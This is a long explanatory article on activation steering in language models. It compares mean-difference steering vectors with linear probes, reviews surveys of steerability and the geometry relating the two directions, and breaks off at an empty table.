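# What Steering a Language Model Shows When No Clean Linear Feature Is Found

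## Steering, probing and the idea that concepts are directions

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. A researcher builds a vector for a concept, such as refusal or weddings, adds it to the numbers the model is computing, and reads what the model then writes. The method works often enough that many researchers treat a working vector as evidence about the model. If adding the refusal vector makes the model refuse, the model presumably represents refusal as a direction in its internal space. The general claim that models encode concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

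A steering vector can work even when other measurements of the same concept conflict with it. The examples' activations may overlap, form separate clusters or lie along a curve, and a probe trained on the same data may find a different direction. To judge such cases, we need to be precise about what each tool measures.

### Inside the model

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers learned in training. A stack of layers then transforms these lists, mixing in information from other tokens, until a final step turns the last list into a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token's path through the stack as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the sum as input and adds its output to it, so at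 any depth the stream equals the token's original list plus everything earlier layers have added.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. It is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, which means hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Layers pass information to later layers by adding vectors to the residual stream. Steering also adds a vector to that stream, which makes it less surprising that steering works.

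### The tools

The commonest steering vector is the mean difference. A researcher runs the model on texts that express a concept and on texts that do not, records the activations h, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it)

To steer, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. Each layer and token position yields its own candidate v, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes taking the final vector from these candidates. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) needed only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while the model continued the phrase "I hate you because". The steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and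 I want to be with you forever." When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

Steering changes a model's activations, and a linear probe reads information from them. The probe is a direction w, fitted to labeled examples so that the score w·h, where h is the activation, predicts whether the concept is present. Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by AUROC. If we draw one example from each group at random, AUROC is the probability that the one with the concept gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

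Ablation removes the component of an activation h that lies along a vector v. The researcher replaces h with h − (h·v̂)v̂, where v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, and checks whether the behavior weakens.

The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and passes it to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers, to see which words the activation already makes likely. It needs no training, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that it strongly predicts how well steering will work.

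A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions W₁, W₂, … and rebuilds each activation as b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where most of the coefficients x are zero. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature. The best-known one, from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers raised its coefficient, the model began writing about the bridge.

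### A small example

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and a researcher had four examples without a concept and four with it. The average activation is (2, 2) without the concept and (6, 4) with it, so the mean difference is v = (4, 2).

| | Activations | Score along v = (4, 2) | Score along w = (7, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the concept | (0, 0), (4, 4), (3, 1), (1, 3) | 0, 24, 14, 10 | 0, 24, 20, 4 |
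| With the concept | (4, 2), (8, 6), (7, 3), (5, 5) | 20, 44, 34, 30 | 26, 50, 46, 30 |

Steering the point (1, 3) with α = 1 moves it to (5, 5), where one of the concept's examples lies. The other three points also land on examples of the concept, so v is close to ideal as a steering vector. It is a good but imperfect detector, because (4, 4), which lacks the concept, scores higher than (4, 2), which has it. Its AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. The direction w = (7, −1), about 35 degrees away from v, separates the groups perfectly because it gives less weight than v does to the diagonal along which both groups are stretched.

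Ablation reverses the ranking. Deleting v sends (5, 5) to (−1, 2) and makes the two groups coincide point for point, so no probe of any kind could tell them apart. Deleting w, the perfect detector, still lets a new probe reach an AUROC of 0.81. Even with data this well-behaved, the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best one for adding or removing it.

### Five claims in one hypothesis

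The linear representation hypothesis has never had one agreed meaning. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version, but the weak one can't be refuted because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of data. It also has to specify what the direction is supposed to do, which could be any of at least five things that don't always occur together.

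A concept is *readable* if a linear probe can predict it. Readability shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. It also depends heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% on the same model. A researcher who tested only black against white would have reported that the board had no linear representation.

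A concept may be *addable*, meaning that adding a vector produces the matching behavior. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a steering vector and a probe are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If the activations are rewritten in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, the steering vector becomes Av, but the probe must become A⁻ᵀw (using the inverse transpose) to keep giving the same scores. In the example above, doubling the first coordinate turns v into (8, 2) and w into (3.5, −1). The angle between them shrinks from 35 to 30 degrees, although nothing about the data has changed. Comparing the two directions is therefore meaningful only after the researcher has chosen how to measure angles, and neither successful probing nor successful steering determines that choice.

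Even when a probe can read a concept from a model's activations, adding a vector for that concept does not always change the model's behavior as intended. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examined failures of language models on medical tasks. A probe could read the signal, but steering with a fixed vector did not correct the failures. Across cases, the probe's confidence had almost no correlation with the effect of steering (−0.002).

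Third, a concept may be *removable*, meaning that ablating its direction weakens the behavior. Adding a vector shows that pushing along it is enough to change the output, but not that the model needs that direction in ordinary use. The forum post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* complains that researchers habitually extract a direction, steer with it and stop there. Arditi and colleagues both added and ablated the direction in their well-known work on refusal. But Yao and colleagues observe that the vector's length mattered when it was added but not when it was ablated, so the two experiments tested slightly different things under the single name "refusal direction".

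The remaining two claims come from Chris Olah's 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Hewitt (2026) quotes Olah's definitions of both in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Under "Composition as Addition", concepts combine by summing, so the activation for feedback in an informal style is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal style. Under "Intensity as Scaling", a vector's length reflects the concept's intensity, so the Monday vector is shorter for a text that is probably about Monday than for one that plainly is. Olah regarded these two properties as the core of linearity and cared much less whether a feature occupies one dimension or several. Hewitt has since built steering vectors that violate both properties.

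A clean linear feature is a single direction that passes all five tests across contexts, not just on one set of prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes a similar hierarchy of properties and notes that steering often works when they are only partly satisfied. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that all of them hold.

### Ways to fall short

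Examples with and without the concept may form diffuse, overlapping clusters along the mean difference, with an AUROC well below 1. This can happen because the concept really is spread out at that layer, or because the vector captures the concept poorly. Models pack more features into the stream than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a mean difference from limited data can pick up whatever else happened to vary between the two sets of texts.

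Activations may also be bimodal, forming two clusters with little in between. If one cluster has the concept and the other lacks it, a probe will do very well, but the gap leaves no natural examples for testing whether the concept is graded along the probe's direction. Steering along the mean difference is harder to justify when the texts with the concept themselves form two clusters. Suppose texts without the concept sit at (0, 0), while half the texts with it sit at (4, 0) and half at (0, 4). The mean difference is (2, 2), and adding it to a point at (0, 0) moves that point to an empty spot between the two clusters. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found a similar pattern for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The shifts that individual activations needed fell into several groups, and the single mean direction was a compromise among them.

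A concept's structure may be curved. In some models the days of the week lie on a circle, and the numbers used in addition lie on a spiral. Adding a mean difference moves an activation in a straight line, which leaves the circle on the way from one point to another. Between opposite points, the line passes through the center, which corresponds to no day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares these straight paths with paths that follow the curve. A circle does not by itself break Olah's two rules, because each day can still have its own direction, with length as intensity, and still sum with other features. But a single direction cannot represent the whole concept of the day of the week.

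Finally, the vector that steers well may point in a very different direction from the probe. In two dimensions, the shape of the clusters easily explained the 35-degree angle between them. With thousands of dimensions, a vector can steer well and be nearly perpendicular to the best probe, and the shape of the clusters may or may not explain why.

Bimodal behavior is easy to confuse with bimodal activations. A model's behavior is bimodal when it either refuses or complies with hardly anything between, or flips from one to the other as α grows. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, takes on a persona under steering. In the paper's account, the vector shifts the log-odds of the behavior, and the probability follows an S-shaped curve as the log-odds change.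 If the log-odds are −6 + 2α, for example, the behavior has a probability of 12% at α = 2, 50% at α = 3 and 88% at α = 4. Equal steps of the activation along a straight line therefore produce a jump in the output. The paper's fitted model predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. So an abrupt switch in what a model writes is not evidence that its activations form two clusters. Activations can also form two clusters without producing an abrupt switch.

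### Why steering came to count as evidence

The modern form of the hypothesis dates from a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers on superposition in toy models. The Othello probes followed in 2023 and the Golden Gate Bridge feature in 2024. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A large share of them assumed the hypothesis to justify a method.

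Steering seemed to fix the main weakness of probes, which can pick up information that the rest of the network ignores. When a steering vector changes the output, something downstream must be responding to it. Turner and colleagues called the success of their method "stronger, experimental evidence of feature linearity", although they limited the causal claim to the contexts they had examined. The argument was reasonable given the evidence at the time, since there was no obvious reason to expect simple arithmetic on activations to work, yet it did for sentiment, toxicity and a range of topics.

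The inference assumes that a vector can steer toward a concept only if the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept. The experiments did not test this assumption. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) advocate steering without relying on it. They require only that adding a vector at some places in the network has predictable effects. In causal terms, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering identifies a control handle, and that claiming the model represents the concept also means claiming that the handle corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation.

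A clean linear feature would close that gap, or nearly so, because reading, adding, removing, combining and grading would all work with the same direction. The evidence is harder to interpret when the vector changes the behavior but the other tests do not support the same direction. What the vector's success then shows about how the model represents the concept, if anything, depends on what else could have made the vector work. Different experimental designs, including those that swap activations between runs instead of adding a vector, rule out different explanations.

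## Surveys of activation geometry: when steering works and when it fails

Since 2024, several groups have built steering vectors for dozens of concepts, measured how clean the linear structure is in each concept's activations, and compared this with how well the concept steers. Concepts with cleaner structure generally steer better, and the trend is strong enough that a vector that works well on messy activations is an exception. But the trend leaves a good deal unexplained, and much of the evidence comes from a single collection of multiple-choice questions.

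### Scoring a steering vector

Most of these surveys use a score that Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, defined for questions with two possible answers. One question, for example, offers the model $10 now or $100 in a week. Taking the $10 shows the behavior that the dataset tests for, a preference for immediate reward. The model gives each answer token a raw score, called a logit, and the difference between the two logits measures which way it leans:

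m = logit(answer that shows the behavior) − logit(other answer)

Tan and colleagues added the steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged m over the test questions at each strength, and fitted a straight line to the averages. The line's slope, the change in average m per unit of strength, is the vector's steerability. A negative slope means the vector moves m opposite to the intended direction.

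They ran the test on 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. In several datasets, steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on nearly half the questions, which they call anti-steerability. Where a vector worked well, its effects on individual questions tended to form a single cluster. In weakly steerable datasets, including the one on immediate reward, the effects more often formed two clusters, sometimes with one on the wrong side of zero.

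The answer format was part of the explanation. The researchers had shuffled the labels so that the answer showing the behavior was (A) as often as (B), yet the vectors still worked better when that answer had one particular letter. The letter was B for a dataset on accepting changes to the model's goals and A for one on self-awareness. In some datasets, this bias and a similar one between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation between questions.

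The datasets ranked similarly in both models (correlation 0.77), even though the models differ in size, architecture and training. Steerability therefore seems to depend mostly on the behavior and the examples that represent it, so later surveys looked for its causes in the activations those examples produce.

### Agreement and separation

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 36 such datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. For each of 250 questions, they computed a difference Δᵢ, the activation with the behavior's answer appended minus the activation with the other answer appended. Their steering vector v was the usual mean of these differences. Two properties of the activations predicted how well v would work on 500 new questions.

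Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector:

agreement = mean of (Δᵢ · v) / (|Δᵢ| |v|)

It equals 1 if all the differences point the same way and falls as they scatter.

The discriminability index d′ measures how far apart the two groups of activations lie along v, compared with how widely each group spreads. If the projections on v have means μ₊ and μ₋ and standard deviations σ₊ and σ₋, then

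d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

When both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to an AUROC of 0.92.

Agreement and d′ usually rise together, but they don't have to. In the eight-point example from the previous section, every point without the concept has a partner exactly (4, 2) away, so agreement is a perfect 1. But the groups overlap along v, and d′ is only 2.3.

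Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ were each associated with larger average effects and fewer reversed questions, with statistically significant rank correlations. The two groups formed tight, separate clusters along v in the most steerable datasets, but were wide and overlapped in the least steerable. Vectors for the six most steerable datasets pushed between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions the wrong way, depending on how the researchers worded the training prompts. For the six least steerable, the share was around half. Over all datasets it was about a third, ranging from 3% to 50% in individual ones.

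*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extended the test to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and to 38 datasets, 12 of them on truthfulness and safety. Its best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the two groups, summed over every dimension. The ratio resembles d′, but d′ counts only the spread along v. The study also included two more elaborate measures. Manifold capacity reflects how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two groups linearly separable, and intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy.

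| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Same, controlling for dataset | Same, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The controls show that the result is not explained by separation and steerability both improving at certain layers, or both being high for a few easy datasets. The simplest measures also did best. The distance between the means, relative to the noise, predicts steering better than subtler features of the activation distributions' shape, which supports the linear picture.

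A vector that steers strongly and consistently therefore probably has fairly clean linear structure behind it, though this inference is much weaker for any single concept. Across all models, the correlation between signal-to-noise ratio and steerability was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. Using it to predict a concept's steerability reduces the typical error by only about a third.

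### Correlates and causes

Separation might predict steering because a well-separated dataset yields a better estimate of the concept's true direction. Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, so *Signatures of Steerability* built artificial activations that had one:

x = αv₀ + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

The direction v₀ represents the concept, and its coefficient α follows a different distribution in each of the two groups. The other directions are noise, and only k of their coefficients are nonzero at a time. The researchers computed the mean difference as usual and measured its cosine with v₀. This cosine had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio, 0.90 with directional agreement, −0.33 with k, and almost zero with the overlap between feature directions.

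When a true direction exists, these measures are good at showing whether the mean difference has found it. They can't show that one exists, because the artificial data contain a single true direction by construction. A low ratio in a real model could mean a poor estimate of a good direction, or that the concept has no single direction.

An experiment with prompts gives a reason not to treat agreement as the cause of good steering. Braun and colleagues built each vector in seven ways, varying whether the training prompt included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, or five worked examples. Vectors for the same behavior had pairwise cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no prompt type clearly steered better than the rest, and with every type, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions.

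The instructions greatly increased directional agreement. According to Braun's longer thesis on these experiments, a vector built from only ten pairs of instruction prompts had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector in most datasets. This is probably because every pair in a dataset contains the same two instructions, so all the differences share whatever those instructions add. High agreement of this kind provides little information about the behavior, and it did not improve steering.

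There were exceptions even among vectors built from the standard prompts. Two datasets ranked only 29th and 32nd of 36 for steerability, even though their vectors stabilized about as quickly as those of the top-ranked datasets, a sign of consistent differences.

Braun suggests that agreement, separation and steerability may all be symptoms of a common cause, a coherent linear representation of the behavior. *Signatures of Steerability* likewise allows for an unknown third variable. To test this, researchers would have to change how a model represents a behavior and see whether steerability changed too, which Braun considers infeasible at present. Of the 38 datasets in *Signatures of Steerability*, 26 come from the collection that Tan and Braun used, so the studies agree partly because they share questions and are not fully independent evidence.

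### Alignment with the output layer

A different kind of survey asks whether the model's own output layer can use the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures this with the logit lens. At each layer, it records the share of prompts for which the lens already ranks the correct next word first. It also trains a small nonlinear network to adjust the activation before the output layer reads it, and records the accuracy again. The two numbers define three regimes:

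- If even the nonlinear network fails, the layer doesn't yet contain the answer, and the paper predicts that no steering method will work there.
- If the network succeeds but the logit lens fails, the information is present, but adding a mean difference will not work. Other methods might.
- If the logit lens succeeds, adding a mean difference should work.

Logit-lens accuracy and the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.18, which was not statistically significant, in a first comparison of concepts as different as arithmetic and geography. These concepts also differed in prompt format and number of possible answers. The study then used concept families with two answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", and matched their templates and group sizes. Across 24 of these families, the rank correlation between the best logit-lens accuracy at any layer and the largest steering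 effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, logit-lens accuracy on continents reached 70%, and steering raised the probability of the target continent by 77 percentage points.

Some of this correlation comes from concepts with zero accuracy, where steering does nothing. Among families with accuracy above 10%, the correlation dropped to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these figures is based on only 9 to 14 families.

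The predictor works because the output layer is approximately linear. Its response to h + v is roughly its response to h plus its response to v, so a vector raises the probability of "Asia" if the output layer, given the vector alone, favors "Asia". When the output layer doesn't favor the target token, steering can fail, as it did for even and odd numbers in Gemma-2-2B. Logit-lens accuracy for this family peaked at 27%, which should have been enough for steering to work, but steering moved the probability by less than one percentage point. When the researchers passed the vector through the output layer, more than 13,000 tokens ranked above "odd".

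The paper describes concepts in its middle regime as nonlinearly encoded, but its own probe results make that label doubtful. A linear probe classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. The paper attributes this to how easy it is to find some separating direction in 2,304 dimensions. Still, a linear direction was enough to pick up whatever the probes detected. Those early layers lacked alignment with the output, which is separate from whether the two groups form clean clusters.

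Output alignment also seems to explain single-word facts better than behaviors. In the four transformer models the study compared, logit-lens accuracy on facts stayed at zero for the first 70–80% of the layers. But Tan and colleagues found that behavior vectors worked best at layer 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. Later layers presumably turn such a vector into a preference between answers, which a measurement taken directly through the output layer could miss.

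### Linear concepts with unstable effects

Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviors that a single direction cannot represent. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain the same unreliability while still assuming that each concept has a fixed direction. They drop the assumption that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, since under superposition not every pair of concepts can.

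Their argument starts from one particular text. Let r be the model's current state and r_c a state from which it would fluently express the target concept. The line from r to r_c is the axis. Several overlapping concepts contribute to the step from r to r_c, and each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The contributions add up to the step, which lies along the axis, so their perpendicular parts must cancel.

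A steering vector is an average over many texts, so it usually deviates from the axis of any particular text. The deviation is perpendicular to the axis, in directions that Gao and colleagues summarize as a plane. If the target concept contributes more to the deviation than all other concepts combined, the deviation helps the concept appear. If the other concepts contribute more, it delays or suppresses the target concept. Two steering vectors at the same angle to the axis can therefore have opposite effects on the same text, depending on which side of the axis they fall. The hypothesis is named after the axis, the plane around it and the sectors within the plane.

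Gao and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, observable vectors can be used to estimate the size of the sideways effect but not to determine whether it will help or hurt. This is because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same observable difference but have the helpful sector in different places. They report finding the predicted structure over 100 concepts, several models and several steering methods. They also question the trend in the other surveys, citing Bas and Novak to say that separability does not track steering consistently across settings and datasets.

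The hypothesis explains how a vector can work well on average and still fail on individual texts, which correlations across datasets don't address. It is hard to test on those failures because, under the hypothesis, nobody can tell the helpful sector from the harmful one in advance. Almost any single result is therefore consistent with it, and support has to come from the overall pattern. But if the hypothesis is even roughly right, unreliable steering doesn't prove that a concept is nonlinear.

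### Averages that hide two groups

Steerability is the slope of an average, so very different sets of individual effects can produce the same steerability. The table uses invented numbers to compare two vectors. Both are applied to the same kind of test, 100 questions on which the unsteered model gives each answer a probability of 50% (m = 0).

| Invented example | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
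| Effect on m at strength 1 | +1.1 on all 100 questions | +2 on 70 questions, −1 on 30 |
| Average effect | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Steerability, if effects scale with strength | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation of the effect | 0 | 1.4 |
| Questions pushed the wrong way | 0% | 30% |
| Probability of the behavior's answer after steering | 75% on all 100 | 88% on 70, 27% on 30 |

The two vectors would look the same in a paper that reported only the average. If the behavior were honesty, vector B would make the model less honest on 30 questions out of 100, which is close to the actual rate of reversals in the experiments by Braun and colleagues.

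The forum note *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* reports that, on a real dataset about support for gun rights, the average rose smoothly as steering became stronger, while a significant fraction of the examples moved the other way. Averaging also hid a difference in a standard sentence-completion task, where a sparse autoencoder feature that appeared to matter for the whole task was active in only one of its two sentence patterns. The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean, but acknowledges that high variance alone doesn't show what caused it.

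A steering vector can also average two groups of examples whose activation differences point in opposite directions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 activation differences are (1, 0) and the other 30 are (−1, 0). The mean difference is (0.4, 0), and directional agreement is 0.4. Adding the mean vector moves the 30 minority examples in the wrong direction.

Braun looked for multimodal structure by plotting the lengths of the differences. In all 36 datasets the lengths followed a single, roughly bell-shaped curve, and their relative spread was about the same whether a dataset steered well or badly. Braun concluded that neither wide nor multimodal distributions caused the poor steering. This is right about length, and it means that examples do not need wildly different steering strengths. But a single peak in the lengths cannot rule out several groups of directions. In the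 invented case, every difference has a length of 1, yet the two groups point in opposite directions. The several groups of corrigibility shifts mentioned in the previous section also differ in direction.

Braun's data show how much the directions disagree. The thesis divides the average length of the individual differences by the length of their mean. This ratio is 1 if all the differences are parallel and grows as they cancel out. It was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all differences had the same length, their average cosine with the mean would be about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least. Random differences would average only about 0.06, so even the least steerable datasets contain a real shared direction. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so even the best vectors in the survey are averages of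 differences that mostly point well away from them.

### Familiar prompts and multiple-choice answers

Tan and colleagues point out that almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region, so successful steering on questions that resemble the training questions supports only local linearity. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a direction should work everywhere. To test this, they added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Steerability under the new prompts correlated with the original steerability (0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen) but was lower on average. Vectors also transferred somewhat less well when the new prompt had changed the model's unsteered behavior more. This is a practical problem because people mostly want steering to produce behavior that the model would not show otherwise. Curved structure is one possible reason for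 such failures, and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* notes that the effects of straight-line steering are less clear where the geometry is not linear.

Except for the word-completion families and Gao and colleagues' experiments, these surveys score steering by the logits of two answer tokens. This puts dozens of behaviors on one scale, but the score can change a lot without changing the model's answer. If steering raises m from −4 to −2, the probability of the behavior's answer rises from 2% to 12%, so the other answer is still far more likely. The standard method also records the training activations at the answer token, where information about the behavior is mixed with information about the letter and the format. The letter biases that Tan and colleagues found suggest that steering vectors capture some of this letter and format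 information.

*Signatures of Steerability* cites earlier evidence that multiple-choice scores generally track how strongly a behavior appears in free writing, and other evidence that steering makes a model's writing less fluent. The study did not test free writing, so steering toward a well-separated concept might strongly shift multiple-choice scores and still damage longer text.

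## Experiments that compare the best detecting direction with the best steering direction

Unlike the surveys in the previous section, which compare many concepts, these experiments test whether the direction that best detects a single concept also steers toward it best. It usually doesn't. Some gap should appear even when a concept is perfectly linear. Several papers treat the gap as a discovery about how models work, but we need to know how large it should be before we draw conclusions from it.

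### Why the two directions differ for a linear concept

Suppose a concept shifts every activation by the same vector δ. The activations with and without the concept then form two groups that differ only in position. The difference between the groups' means is δ, and adding δ to the activations without the concept moves them exactly onto the group with it, so no vector could match that group better.

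A probe has a different job. Its scores w·h should differ a lot between the groups and little within them. Let Σ be the within-group covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The average scores of the two groups differ by w·δ, and the scores within each group have variance wᵀΣw, so the discriminability index from the previous section becomes

d′(w) = (w·δ) / √(wᵀΣw)

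Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives Σw = cδ, where c is a number that affects only the length of w. The best probe is therefore

w = Σ⁻¹δ

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC. This formula gives the direction (7, −1) in the earlier eight-point example.

If the mean difference is (1, 0) and the two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each group, the formula gives a probe proportional to (1, −0.9), which lies 42 degrees from the mean difference. The second coordinate alone carries no information about the concept, since its average is the same in both groups. But it is correlated with the noise in the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate cancels most of that noise. The gap between the group means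 stays at 1 while the variance of the scores within each group falls from 1 to 0.19, which raises d′ from 1 to 2.3 and AUROC from about 0.76 to 0.95.

The same subtraction makes the probe a worse steering vector. Adding (1, −0.9) gives the full shift in the first coordinate, but it also changes the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect. The steered points end up about two standard deviations off target along the target group's narrow axis.

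The angle can be much larger than 42 degrees. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-group variance across all directions, then by Kantorovich's inequality the lowest possible cosine between the probe and the mean difference is 2√κ/(1+κ). A cosine of 0.12, or 83 degrees, becomes possible once κ reaches about 280, which would not be unusual in a space with thousands of dimensions. But the cosine is always positive if both directions come from the same texts, layer and token position.

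*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) considers a model with a truth direction and a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction isn't perpendicular to it. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from the second feature, while the mean difference recovers the truth direction itself. On simple true and false statements in Llama-2 models, the mean difference was about as accurate as other probes and had more effect on whether the model labeled a statement true or false. A gap between the probe and the steering vector is therefore not evidence against a linear feature.

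### A geometry that relates the two

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used the model's output step to derive a different relation. In that step, each word y has a vector γ(y) and a probability proportional to exp(h·γ(y)), where h is the model's final activation. They define a concept such as male-to-female by word pairs like king and queen or man and woman. If the concept is linear, the differences γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) point in the same direction, g.

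They prove that g is a probe. When the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are proportional to h·g. But g is not generally the right vector to add. Suppose g is (1, 0) for male-to-female and (1, 1) for English-to-French. Adding (1, 0) makes female words more likely, but also French words, because (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1. Adding (1, −1) instead has the same effect on gender and none on language. So a vector that steers one concept without affecting the other can lie 45 degrees from the first concept's probe, even though both concepts are linear and there is no noise.

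In general, the steering vector must be perpendicular to the word directions of every concept that can vary independently of the target. Park and colleagues look for one matrix M that converts each probe g into its steering vector Mg. M defines what they call the causal inner product. Under this inner product, independent concepts are perpendicular, and each concept's probe and steering vector coincide. In practice, they set M to the inverse covariance of the word vectors γ over the whole vocabulary.

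Both derivations use an inverse covariance. The first uses the inverse covariance of the activations to turn a steering vector into a probe, while the second uses the inverse covariance of the output-word vectors to turn a probe into a steering vector. The formulas don't conflict, because the two covariances are different.

The theory covers the final layer and concepts that single words express, whereas most steering happens earlier and targets whole behaviors. Park and colleagues acknowledge that many matrices meet their conditions and that they have no principle for preferring theirs. Their tests on Llama-2-7B found the predicted perpendicular pattern, but the forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such patterns appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. If so, the pattern is weak evidence for this geometry. Yao and colleagues noted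 that without a settled geometry, the angle between a probe and a steering vector has no settled value.

### A path from the probe to the mean difference

Most earlier experiments compared two fixed directions at some chosen strength. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the directions in between as well:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the covariance correction is strongest and w(λ) is close to the best probe. As λ grows, λI outweighs Σ and w(λ) turns toward the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, the angle between w(λ) and the mean difference falls from 42 degrees at λ = 0 to 24 degrees at λ = 1 and 5 degrees at λ = 10. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in units of τ, the average within-group variance per dimension, because raw variances differ greatly between models.

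They also made sure that no direction could do better merely by disturbing the model more. For each direction, they measured how much steering changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then compared the directions at strengths that produced the same small change.

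The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at one layer a little before the middle. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood margin between a question's true answer and its most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive versus negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. In a wider test at ten depths, the best steering direction was again closer to the mean difference than the best detecting direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 55 of those 59, the set of directions statistically tied for best at steering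 didn't overlap with the set tied for best at detection.

How badly the probe steers is less consistent. In the main experiment, the texts used for probing differed from the prompts used for steering. A sentiment probe, for instance, read up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with matching texts:

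| Effect of the direction at λ = τ, as a multiple of the mean difference's effect | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
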